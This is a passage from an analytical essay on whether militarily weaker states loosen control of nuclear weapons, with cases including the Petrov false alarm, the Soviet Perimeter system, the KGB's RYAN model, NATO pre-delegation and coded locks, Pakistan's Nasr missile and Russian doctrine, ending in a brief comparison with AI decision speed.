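| Soviet RYAN model | Overall power, by the KGB's estimate | Part of the assessment of American strength | Meant to give earlier warning |
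| North Korea's 2022 law | Conventional and nuclear forces | Nothing confirmed | Shorter, if forces follow the law |
| China's launch on warning | Warheads and early warning | Detection and some analysis | Shorter |
| Russia's Poseidon | Conventional forces and missile defence | Delivery of the warhead | Longer |

### Soviet vulnerability and the Petrov incident

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was behind in protecting its strategic nuclear weapons, though not in how many it had (more than 7,000). *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a partly declassified American review, found that Soviet bombers would have needed hours or days to prepare for war. Only about 15 to 18% of Soviet missile submarines were on patrol or heading out to patrol at any time. Moscow also knew, through a spy ring in the U.S. Navy, how well the Americans could track those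 submarines.

American analysts simulated a surprise attack and estimated that Soviet forces could then have delivered only about 1,500 of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their war aims. That is roughly a fifth of the late-1970s arsenal. With s = 0.2 and C = B, the threshold for launching on warning would have been 56%.

The Soviet military compensated by keeping about 95% of its silo-based missiles ready to launch within several minutes. In some exercises, missiles left their silos within three minutes of the order. The advisory board believed that this readiness made up for the weakness of the bombers and submarines. This is good evidence that vulnerability can lead to a hair-trigger posture, but the United States also kept thousands of warheads ready for immediate launch, even though its submarines were safer.

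In most cases, Soviet leaders would have had no more than ten minutes to confer, agree and issue orders after confirming an attack. By 1983, new radars and satellites had increased the warning of an American missile attack from about 13 minutes to about 30. That year NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that these could reach Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. Warsaw Pact sources credited the missiles with a range of 2,500 kilometres, but the true range was 1,800, and by American figures they could not reach Moscow.

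The new satellites soon produced a false alarm, which Stanislav Petrov had to judge in September 1983. A siren sounded, and a large red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". The computer gave the alert its highest level of confidence. Petrov later said he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds of a real attack at 50–50. He reported a malfunction to his superiors. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

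At even odds, a government that weighed C and B equally would have had no reason to fire, even if it expected to lose its whole force. But Petrov would not have made that decision. If he had passed on the alert, leaders who already feared an attack would have had minutes to judge a report that the computer rated as highly reliable. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display showing the flash the satellite had measured would have been safer than one announcing a missile strike.

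Petrov was on duty because the Soviet military had kept a person between its sensors and its leaders. The incident is therefore better evidence that launch on warning is dangerous than that a lagging state gave up control. Warning computers in the United States, the leading side, also falsely reported Soviet attacks in 1979, after someone loaded a training exercise into them, and in 1980, because of a faulty chip.

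### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) described the system after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it and American officials who confirmed important details.

In a crisis, the Soviet General Staff would send a special radio station a message that contained part of the codes needed to unlock nuclear missiles and allowed the station to act independently. If the station's equipment lost contact with the General Staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would put together a launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna. Rockets carrying radio transmitters would then launch automatically from sites up to 600 miles away. During flights of about 30 minutes, they would broadcast firing signals directly to nuclear missiles, which could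 launch without their local crews.

American intelligence tracked a Soviet test on November 13, 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to a large missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The two launches were 40 minutes apart.

Accounts disagree about how much people could still decide. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. According to Horowitz and colleagues, who drew on interviews with former Soviet officers, the system would wait about 15 minutes to an hour for an order to stop. It would then pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker, who would fire the communications rockets themselves. A 2009 Wired article, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation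 summarised, said that one man with a launch button would make the decision.

David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet system, called these officers a "human firewall" in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action*. He said they had criteria to apply and that the system "wasn't fully automatic". Most accounts describe a few people at the end of a largely automatic process, but they differ mainly on whether soldiers drilled to follow orders would have stopped to think.

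Some former officials said the Soviet Union never put such a system into service. They may have meant a fully automatic version, because several other sources confirm that Perimeter was active. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still modernising it.

Perimeter loosened human control, but it may also have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. Former Soviet officers said it was meant to take pressure off their own leaders, who might otherwise have felt they had to launch their weapons before losing them. In the formula, a surviving missile that never receives an order counts as lost, so Perimeter increased the usable share of the force by making surviving missiles more likely to fire. If it raised that share from 10% to 50%, the threshold for launching on warning would rise from 53% to 67% when C equals B. Perimeter also waited for actual nuclear explosions, so a false satellite warning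 caused by sunlight could not trigger it.

Along with those benefits, Perimeter brought a new risk that it would send a launch order by mistake while switched on. Blair thought the size of this risk was impossible to know, but that it clearly rose in a crisis. Nobody can therefore say whether Perimeter made accidental war more or less likely overall.

The Soviet Union clearly built Perimeter because it feared a strike on its command, but it is less clear that it chose a machine because it was lagging. The United States had the same fear and also used automation, including a network introduced in 1968 that could deliver a launch order after an attack had destroyed the command centres, if a person had started the process. But it left the decision to people by pre-delegating authority to some military commanders. The Soviet leadership kept launch authority with about three politicians at most,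 and the advisory board found no evidence that they had delegated it to the General Staff or the commanders of the nuclear forces. The leadership may have wanted guaranteed retaliation because it was vulnerable, and may have preferred equipment and a handful of people in a bunker because, as an autocracy, it was reluctant to trust its officers.

Some American analysts have since argued for something similar. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who wrote in 2019 that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The government has not adopted the idea, but the proposal suggests that fear of losing the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can make automation attractive even in a country that leads in most military technology.

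### RYAN and the scare of 1983

From 1979, the KGB used a program called VRYAN, or simply RYAN, to compare Soviet and American strength. It ran on a large database of military, political and economic factors, many chosen because Soviet experts thought these factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the database up to date. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. KGB analysts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, would ideally have 70, and would be in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

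These numbers from the advisory board make RYAN an unusually direct record of perceived lag, but they reveal little about what Soviet leaders would have done. RYAN automated an assessment and could not fire weapons. The board's report mentions a possible pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the board found no evidence that the leadership had made plans based on the model or that the model was connected to military operations.

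RYAN could still have mattered by changing how likely leaders thought an attack was before an alarm. In the earlier example, raising the expected chance of attack from one in a million to 2% made a nearly worthless alarm convincing. A model that kept showing Soviet decline could have raised leaders' expectations of an attack in this way, especially since most of them had trained as engineers and may have trusted a calculation more than an analyst's opinion.

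Historians disagree about how close this came to causing a war. RYAN was also the name of a wider intelligence programme, begun in 1981, in which Soviet agents looked for signs of a surprise attack. The CIA (1997) concluded that the fear behind it was probably genuine, because the KGB believed the balance of power was turning against the Soviet Union. Another CIA article, *The 1983 War Scare*, argues that Soviet leaders wanted the information less to retaliate than to attack the new American missile sites first.

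The fear supposedly peaked in November 1983 during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet military put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. American records published by the National Security Archive describe "a high level of Soviet military activity" during the exercise. The advisory board thought American intelligence had been wrong in 1984 to dismiss Soviet fears as propaganda.

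In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise was cover for an attack and never considered striking first. He describes RYAN in 1983 as little more than a young research project. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his East German counterpart that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Andropov thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting.

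Miles has better evidence of what Soviet leaders thought because he used records from their side. The American reports have better evidence of what Soviet forces did, but ordinary caution could also explain an alert. In both accounts, Soviet leaders worried about falling behind, but neither account shows that this worry led them to let a computer make a decision about nuclear weapons.

### North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

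North Korea is far behind the United States and South Korea in conventional forces, and its nuclear arsenal is small. In September 2022 its parliament passed a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole power over nuclear weapons and also covers the case in which he can no longer command them. If a hostile attack endangers the nuclear command system, North Korean forces are to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance.

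The word "automatically" could describe standing orders that officers carry out once they lose contact with Kim, much like the American commanders' advance authority, rather than a machine that fires. There is no public evidence that North Korea has connected sensors to its missiles, and a country with poor early warning would struggle to build a reliable version of Perimeter. If a broken cable registered as an attack, the system could launch missiles and provoke retaliation that destroyed the regime.

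In 2023 North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution and tested the Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel intercontinental missile. Crews do not have to fuel it before launch, so they can fire it sooner and an enemy has less time to find it on the ground. State media have also reported drills with a nuclear command system that they call the "nuclear trigger". Outsiders cannot tell how much of the country's command system is automatic.

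North Korea's fear of losing its leader in a strike fits the timing better than military weakness alone. The country had been the weaker side for decades, yet its previous law, from 2013, allowed nuclear use only on the supreme commander's final order. South Korea has openly planned to destroy North Korean missiles before they fire and to strike the leadership in a war. When one man holds all the authority, killing him might prevent any retaliation. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* similarly argues that highly centralised command nodes in networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

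Kim's wish to control everything creates part of the vulnerability that the law is supposed to fix, because a regime that trusted several people with launch authority would have less need for an automatic order. He may have published the law mainly to discourage attempts to kill him, in which case his actual orders could be more cautious than the text.

### China's move towards launch on warning

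Vulnerable nuclear powers do not always adopt a hair-trigger posture. For decades China was one of the most vulnerable. It tested its first weapon in 1964, and in the early 2000s it still had only about 20 missiles that could reach all of the United States. Yet it stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate after an attack, perhaps days later.

One explanation is that Chinese leaders thought a few surviving weapons would be enough to deter an attack. As in the example of the 50 launchers, a state that needs only one weapon to survive can wait, even if it expects to lose almost all of them. China also had no satellites that could detect a launch, so it could not have fired on warning.

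China's nuclear posture has changed as the country has become stronger. By the Pentagon's estimates, China had more than 600 warheads by 2024 and had built about 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military describes a growing capacity for "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese term for launch on warning. According to the report, Chinese satellites can detect a missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and the alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes.

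China is still behind the United States in warheads, submarines and experience with early warning. According to Horowitz and colleagues, it is investing in AI that would help troops recognise and respond to an attack faster, partly because its officials fear missing a real one. This fits their claim about insecure states, but the AI is for detection and advice, and Chinese leaders have kept the decision to fire for themselves. In 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.

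China's posture over time fits the claim less well, because it was most relaxed when China was furthest behind. China may have become more worried as American missile defences and precise conventional weapons improved, which would make a small force that survived an attack less useful. It may also have adopted launch on warning because it could finally afford the satellites, radars and silos. A state needs some capability before it can take this kind of risk, so a distant laggard may look cautious only because it has no warning system to rely on.

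### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon torpedo is the clearest case of a state building an autonomous weapon because it doubts its second-strike capability. It is designed to get past American missile defences, not to arrive quickly. Even at its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take more than a day and a half to reach New York by the most direct route. President Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested one with its nuclear reactor running.

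Because a Poseidon torpedo takes so long to reach its target, two governments could agree to stop fighting while it was still on its way. Russia could call it back only through a communication link, which an enemy or a third party might also use to interfere with it. Without a link, nobody could stop the torpedo. A ballistic missile cannot be called back either, but its flight lasts only about half an hour.

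How autonomous Poseidon would be is uncertain. A Russian source suggested it might use AI to avoid enemy anti-submarine forces. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects its routes to be simple and fairly direct, because simple systems are more reliable. Horowitz and colleagues see a larger change in an uncrewed nuclear bomber or submarine that could go on patrol and return. A missile or torpedo is launched only after someone has decided to attack, whereas a patrolling craft would carry nuclear weapons for weeks with nobody aboard. It could also fall into another country's hands, as an uncrewed American stealth aircraft did when it came down in Iran in 2011.

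Poseidon fits the claim that an insecure state accepts risks to secure its second strike, but not the idea that such a state rushes to fire. If Russian leaders trusted the torpedo to get through, they would have less reason to launch other weapons on warning of an attack, though the reassurance is limited because the torpedo cannot reach inland targets.

### War games with a threatened command system

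In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and her co-authors Schechter and Shaffer used a war game to test whether people who fear losing control of nuclear weapons want to automate them. The 580 players, who included military officers, government officials, academics and students, played in 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

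The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some teams learned that the neighbour had a cyberattack that could probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons. Some learned that they had such an attack themselves. Others were told both facts or neither.

| Who could disable the other's nuclear command | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
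|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

Some vulnerable teams did decide to loosen control. One planned to disable its command network and move its forces to an "autonomous level". Another would have authorised lower commanders to retaliate if the neighbour attacked either the country or its command system, and would have told the neighbour so. Schneider and colleagues found this alarming because the players replaced an uncertain vulnerability with confidence in an arrangement that could fail by accident. They support the finding with quotations from the teams' plans but don't compare how often each group automated, so the evidence shows that the temptation exists but not how common it is.

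Vulnerability made players more cautious about using nuclear weapons. Among teams that only the neighbour could disable, 60% of players in the first crisis and 48% in the second said their weakness had restrained their nuclear use. Several doubted that their weapons would work when fired. The launch formula leaves out this possibility by assuming that a government can still fire before the attack arrives.

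The two states differed only in cyber capability, so the game did not test what happens when a state is weaker overall. But it randomly assigned teams to lead or lag in a capability that mattered, which did not happen in any of the historical cases. The teams with the advantage were the most willing to use nuclear weapons. Many saw a chance to disable the neighbour's arsenal before it could fire, and they trusted their cyberattack more than its description justified. About 30% of the teams without a cyberattack still included one in their plans for the second crisis.

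The players faced no real consequences, and the cyberattack was more powerful than any a state is likely to have. Still, the pattern suggests that leaders and laggards may create different dangers. The laggards were tempted to give up control, which could lead to an accidental war, and the leaders were tempted to attack while they had the advantage, which is what insecure states fear. One vulnerable player also saw that moving the command system off digital networks and back to analogue equipment could reduce the danger without handing over the decision.

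## Tactical nuclear weapons as a substitute for conventional strength

In the late 1950s the United States gave lower commanders authority over nuclear weapons, a step that the vulnerable teams in Schneider's war game only planned. It did so partly because NATO feared that the Soviet army could overrun western Europe. Pakistan and Russia later also came to rely on small nuclear weapons against stronger conventional forces. NATO's experience is the best-documented precedent for a weaker side accepting looser control over dangerous weapons, because the American government has declassified many of its records.

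### The always/never dilemma

Every nuclear state wants its weapons to always work when its leaders order their use, and never to be used otherwise. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, explains that steps towards one aim usually work against the other. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma. If a government lets local commanders fire on their own authority, an enemy can't prevent a launch by destroying a headquarters, but any of those commanders could start a nuclear war. If it locks the weapons away and requires several approvals, the order may come too late.

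Suppose an army has 100 batteries of nuclear missiles, each of which needs a code from headquarters before it can fire. If an attack has a 30% chance of cutting communications, it has the same chance of leaving all the missiles useless when the army needs them. Handing out the codes in advance removes that risk. But if each battery then has a one in 10,000 chance of firing without an order during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. With 1,000 batteries, it is nearly 10%.

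Tactical nuclear weapons make the dilemma worse because of their short range. They have to be near the front to be useful, where an enemy could capture or destroy them within hours.

Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, argues that every nuclear state gives its forces the ability to fire at some point, and that the important question is when. He distinguishes this ability from the authority to fire, which leaders can withhold even from a unit that holds a working weapon. Arceneaux classifies states by the same timing. Under "delegative" control, units hold usable weapons in peacetime. Under "conditional" control, they receive them early in a crisis, and under "assertive" control, only late in one, usually after heavy conventional fighting. Handing weapons out early in a crisis also risks provoking an attack, because an enemy who sees warheads leaving storage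 may expect to be hit and strike first.

### NATO in the 1950s and 1960s

In the strategy paper MC 48, NATO (1954) expected Soviet ground forces to outnumber its own by at least two to one. Its Military Committee concluded that NATO could not defend Europe with the resources available unless it used nuclear weapons immediately, and that a delay of even a few hours could be fatal. The committee also considered the Soviet political system a military advantage, because Moscow could decide at once while NATO's members had to reach agreement.

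The gap in conventional forces was partly NATO's choice. According to Time's *NATO Atomic Strategy*, the alliance had once aimed for as many as 97 divisions but kept lowering its goal, partly to suit what its members felt able to spend. NATO was also ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, so it had a ready substitute for the soldiers it lacked.

The United States sent nuclear bombs, artillery shells and short-range missiles to Europe. The smallest weapon was the Davy Crockett, a 76-pound projectile that soldiers fired from a recoilless gun with a maximum range of two to four kilometres. Brookings' *The Davy Crockett* gives its yield as between 10 tons and one kiloton of TNT. The United States built 2,100, and its army deployed them from 1961 to 1971. A tank moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers four kilometres in 12 minutes, so a crew facing a Soviet advance could not have waited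 long for permission to fire. General John Galvin, who later commanded NATO's forces in Europe, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) about classes in which soldiers measured the wind and drew small fallout diagrams.

President Dwight Eisenhower began giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, at first only for defending American territory against air attack. In 1957 he authorised broader instructions, which officials revised until 1960. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes these instructions. They let a few top commanders, including those in charge of American forces in Europe and of the strategic bombers, use nuclear weapons if they had no time or no means to reach the president. The permission lasted only until they could contact the president or a successor.

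It covered a nuclear attack on the United States and also a major assault, nuclear or not, on large American forces abroad. If Warsaw Pact tanks and artillery had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

Eisenhower knew this was risky. *Safety Not Guaranteed* cites his worry that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war. In 1958 he objected that letting a local commander decide "would be getting pretty far out", and he had officials tighten the wording of the instructions so that nobody could assume the authority by accident. He also wanted only six or seven commanders to read them. Burr thinks Eisenhower tolerated the remaining danger because he did not expect Soviet leaders to make decisions that would destroy their own country.

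NATO's weakness on the ground best explains the permission to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The earlier permission to use them for air defence had more to do with speed, since a bomber over North America would have left little time to consult the president, regardless of NATO's ground strength in Germany. The National Security Archive describes presidents as willing to allow "almost automatic" nuclear use against incoming bombers while trying to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

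Pre-delegation also continued after the United States had overcome its conventional weakness. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept Eisenhower's instructions. The newspaper's sources said in 1998 that some elements of the instructions still existed, and by then the United States had the world's strongest conventional forces.

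More people were able to fire nuclear weapons than Eisenhower's instructions authorized. In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases where allied aircraft stood on runways with American nuclear weapons aboard. In a 1962 hearing transcript published by the National Security Archive, the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, called the American guard over such weapons "just a token custody". He worried about sabotage, theft and a "Colonel's Revolt". At one base, the committee found that the link to NATO's commander in Paris depended on commercial and local telephone lines.

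According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to allies until plans were under way for coded locks, which became known as permissive action links. The main version was an electromechanical device that kept a bomb or warhead from working until someone entered a preset number. Some bombs could not be fitted with this device quickly, so engineers planned to put a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. They also planned to store the plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents.

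In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those in American hands. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and a memo from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who expected the work to cost about $23 million and to finish by August 1964. Wiesner thought the locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter soldiers from firing without orders, even in combat, but he could not guarantee that they would stop an organised group from using a weapon it had seized. He also had no lock to propose for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that might be placed far forward, where an enemy was most likely to overrun it.

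American commanders objected for the reason the dilemma predicts. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Holifield's committee that troops might find their weapons "inoperative" if an explosion destroyed a headquarters or communications failed. Holifield had wanted locks to prevent misuse of weapons on allied bases, but he too thought them unnecessary for weapons wholly in American hands. Wiesner's memo offered a way around the problem. The government could release the numbers to American custodians in the field if circumstances demanded it, though this would restore the old risk along with the old readiness.

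NATO was still short of troops when Kennedy tightened control over nuclear weapons. In September 1962 Lemnitzer put its strength in the central sector at just over 26 divisions, and he considered 30 the minimum. Kennedy added the locks because he distrusted the existing safeguards and engineers could offer a better one, not because NATO's conventional forces had recovered.

In the mid-1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said the number of weapons had doubled in five years to about 7,000, according to a newspaper headline quoted by Unredacted (2015), the National Security Archive's blog. In 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response", a strategy of meeting an attack with conventional forces first if possible, but it kept the option of using nuclear weapons before an enemy did.

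The largest cuts came after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. The Los Angeles Times reported that in October 1991 NATO's defence ministers endorsed the withdrawal from Europe of all 1,300 nuclear artillery shells and all 700 warheads for Lance missiles. They also agreed to halve the number of nuclear bombs, to 700. The cuts fit the idea that a weaker side relies less on nuclear weapons once it recovers, but NATO had also lost its main enemy, which could also explain them.

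Reliance on nuclear weapons may also have prolonged the conventional weakness that was one reason for it. Holifield told Lemnitzer that allies should not treat American nuclear support as an excuse to cut their own conventional forces. Lemnitzer agreed that countries that had by then recovered from the Second World War were inclined to "let George do it".

### Pakistan and the Nasr missile

Pakistan has a much smaller economy and weaker conventional forces than India. In a crisis in 2001–02, India took so long to mobilise its army that it lost the chance of surprise. Indian planners then developed Cold Start, in which up to eight armoured brigades would advance up to 50 kilometres into Pakistan and stop before doing anything that might provoke nuclear retaliation. According to *Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons and Their Impact on Stability* (Ahmed, 2016), most of Pakistan's strategists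 think the country needs small nuclear weapons to deter such an attack.

Pakistan may have been responding partly to an expected gap in conventional strength. Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas* argues that India never actively implemented its Cold Start plan, so the plan was not a genuine threat.

Pakistan responded with Nasr, a missile with a range of 60 kilometres that it first tested in April 2011. The launcher can carry four missiles and drive away after firing. Three Pakistani physicists, Pervez Hoodbhoy, A. H. Nayyar and Zia Mian, argue that the missiles would do little to stop an invasion because each would destroy only a few tanks. If they are right, Pakistan accepted the dangers of a battlefield weapon for little military gain.

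Narang called Pakistan's posture "asymmetric escalation" in his 2014 book on regional nuclear powers. A state with this posture threatens to use nuclear weapons first, and early, if a stronger army attacks it. The threat works only if the weapons are ready and soldiers can use them quickly, so Narang expects such a state to face a higher risk of accidents and unauthorised use than one that plans only to retaliate. In his account, states tend to choose this posture when a stronger conventional force is close by and no powerful ally will reliably step in.

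Pakistan's government denies having loosened control. It says the National Command Authority, a body of political and military leaders, controls Nasr like any other nuclear missile, and that the army will not station it near the border or let field commanders decide when to use it. In 2016, Ahmed found no evidence that Pakistan had deployed tactical nuclear weapons or reorganised its forces to fight a nuclear war.

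Some Pakistani experts doubt that central control would survive a real invasion. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked in the organisation that manages the arsenal, thinks pre-delegation would be inevitable because "battle effectiveness of the nuclear force will trump centralized control". Naeem Ahmad Salik, another former officer there, thinks Nasr may lead to pre-delegation and considers that dangerous. The political scientist Zafar Nawaz Jaspal also expects Nasr to be a weapon for fighting wars, but he wants field commanders to control it. Khan and Salik know the system well, but they are predicting what Pakistan would do in a war it has not fought.

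Pakistan's known safeguards work better in peacetime than in war. It reportedly keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. It has also built its own version of coded locks, but Arceneaux notes that its forces may be able to bypass them in a crisis.

A partial test came in May 2025, when India attacked targets in Pakistan after a massacre of tourists in Kashmir. Indian missiles reached as far as the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad and the Bholari base near Karachi, according to *Pakistan Army Rocket Force Command Signals* (2026), by the Indian think tank CLAWS. Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. The defence minister denied this and called nuclear use "a very distant possibility", according to The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026). Pakistan maintained that the fighting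 had not reached the threshold for using Nasr.

The crisis showed that a battlefield nuclear weapon can't fill every gap in conventional strength. Pakistan had designed Nasr to stop tanks, but India used aircraft, drones and missiles, so the crisis did not test the predictions about field commanders.

After India exposed Pakistan's weakness, Pakistan created an Army Rocket Force Command that will have only conventional missiles. According to South Asian Voices (2025), Pakistan had so few missiles that it had described several types as suitable for both conventional and nuclear warheads while keeping them mainly for nuclear use. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, presents the new force as a way to balance India without relying too much on nuclear weapons. The force also carries a risk, since War on the Rocks warns that weapons that make a limited war easier to control also make it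 easier to start.

### Russia since 1993

Russia inherited a huge army from the Soviet Union but could not afford to train or equip it. In 1993 it dropped the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first. It watched the United States use precision weapons in Iraq and Yugoslavia. In a 1999 exercise, its forces simulated nuclear strikes after failing to stop a conventional attack from the west. Its 2000 doctrine allowed nuclear use against a large conventional attack "in situations critical to the national security."

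At its weakest, Russia relied more on nuclear weapons in its plans but kept fewer tactical ones and guarded them more closely. The Soviet Union probably had more than 15,000 tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, while American estimates of Russia's current stock run from 1,000 to 2,000. Moscow pulled these warheads out of the other former Soviet republics by mid-1992, largely because it feared losing control of them as the Soviet Union broke up.

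Under Russian doctrine, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons, though Arceneaux says the procedure also involves the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Russia keeps its tactical warheads in central storage, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Arceneaux expects Russia to move the warheads to military bases early in a crisis and probably to remove their coded locks, which makes the arrangement a case of conditional control. NATO might consider striking the warheads during the move, which would give Russia a reason to use them before losing them.

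Russia's doctrine became more restrictive as its army recovered. In 2010, after the government began a major military reform, Russia limited nuclear use against a conventional attack to cases where "the very existence of the state" was under threat. The 2014 version kept this wording and gave conventional weapons a larger role in deterrence.

The war in Ukraine reversed this trend. In November 2024, after heavy losses, Russia adopted its current policy, which allows nuclear use if a conventional attack creates a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. That is a lower threshold than a threat to the state's existence. In 2023, President Putin said that Russia had begun moving tactical warheads to Belarus, though under Russian control.

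Russia's statements may exaggerate its willingness to use tactical nuclear weapons, because they are also meant to discourage Western help for Ukraine. In autumn 2022 Russian troops retreated from much of the Kharkiv region and from the city of Kherson, which Russia had just claimed to annex. American officials took the danger seriously but said they saw no sign that Russia was preparing its nuclear weapons for use. As far as outsiders can tell, Russia did not hand warheads to its retreating forces. This seems to count against Arceneaux's prediction of early delegation, although Putin may not have seen those defeats as a threat to the country or to his rule.

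### Weak states that kept their warheads apart

China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles during the decades when it was far behind the United States and the Soviet Union, and Arceneaux writes that its political leaders controlled them tightly. A political commissar oversees the stored warheads and releases them to missile units only on orders from China's top political and military leaders. The Central Military Commission, which the leader of the Communist Party usually chairs, commands the missile force directly.

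China's distance from its enemies cannot fully explain this restraint. After border clashes in 1969, the Soviet Union stationed dozens of divisions along the Chinese frontier. But China had a huge population and territory, and it planned to draw an invader in and wear it down. It could lose ground for months without losing the war, whereas NATO thought it could hold out for only hours.

India is weaker than China in conventional and nuclear forces, and it lost a border war to China in 1962. Even so, it adopted a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, and for decades civilian scientists kept the nuclear components apart from the military's missiles and aircraft. The Himalayas make a rapid Chinese advance on India's main cities difficult, so India had less reason to plan for early use of nuclear weapons.

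Civilian leaders in China and India also wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from their armed forces. Arceneaux argues that assertive control usually reflects political distrust of the military. The same distrust can encourage a ruler to automate, as with the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, but in these two countries it mainly led to separate storage.

China and India have both moved towards higher readiness as they have become stronger. China's new silos and warning satellites would support launch on warning. India now has submarines on patrol and missiles in sealed canisters, both of which make it hard to store warheads separately from missiles. In these cases, more money and better technology therefore loosened control more than weakness did.

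North Korea fits the claim better. Arceneaux thinks its weak conventional forces and its fear of an attack on the regime would push it to distribute nuclear weapons early in a crisis. He also knows of no evidence that it uses coded locks. But he infers most of this from North Korea's official statements and circumstances.

### Did reliance follow weakness?

The table separates how much a state plans to rely on nuclear weapons from how tightly it controls them, two things the claim tends to combine.

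| Side and period | Conventional position | Planned reliance on nuclear weapons | Control of tactical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 1954–60 | Heavily outnumbered | Immediate use | Pre-delegation and weak custody |
| NATO, 1961–67 | Still weaker, but improving | Later use, with more weapons | Coded locks, with pre-delegation apparently continuing |
| NATO, 1991 | Main threat gone | Large withdrawals | Fewer weapons to control |
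| Pakistan, 2011–16 | Weaker, and fearful of a quick invasion | New battlefield missile | Central, by official account |
| Pakistan, 2025–26 | Weakness exposed by Indian strikes | More weight on conventional missiles | No known delegation |
| Russia, 1993–2000 | Much weaker | Broader conditions for first use | Warheads moved into storage |
| Russia, 2010–14 | Recovering | Narrower conditions | Central storage |
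| Russia, 2022–24 | Heavy losses in Ukraine | Broader conditions | Mostly central storage, some reportedly in Belarus |

Planned reliance on tactical nuclear weapons tracks conventional weakness fairly well. It rose when NATO, Pakistan and Russia feared a conventional defeat, and in NATO and Russia it fell when the fear eased. Russia is the most useful case because its doctrine changed in both directions while its nuclear arsenal stayed roughly equal to that of the United States. The main exceptions are that NATO's stockpile kept growing in the 1960s as its conventional forces improved, and that Pakistan turned to conventional missiles after 2025.

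Conventional weakness has led states to rely on tactical nuclear weapons much more consistently than it has led them to give up central control of those weapons. Only NATO in the 1950s clearly gave up control because its conventional forces were weaker, and it tightened control again while it was still outnumbered. Pakistan and Russia planned to rely on nuclear weapons, but the available evidence suggests that they kept them under central control in peacetime. Both might give up that control in a war that threatened the state, but neither has yet faced that choice.

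The cases also show that a laggard has a much stronger reason to give up control if it expects to lose quickly than if it merely expects to stay behind. NATO expected a stronger army to overrun it within days or weeks, before its governments could agree on a response. China and India were each weaker than a rival but expected to survive a long war, and they kept their warheads separate from their delivery systems.

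### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Safety Not Guaranteed* treats pre-delegation and coded locks as earlier versions of the choice between performance and safety that states now face with AI. The comparison works best for armies that expect to fight under pressure. With both nuclear weapons and AI, the weaker side fears that a correct decision will come too late. NATO thought it could not wait hours for political approval, and an air-defence crew facing a swarm of drones may not be able to wait seconds for an operator.

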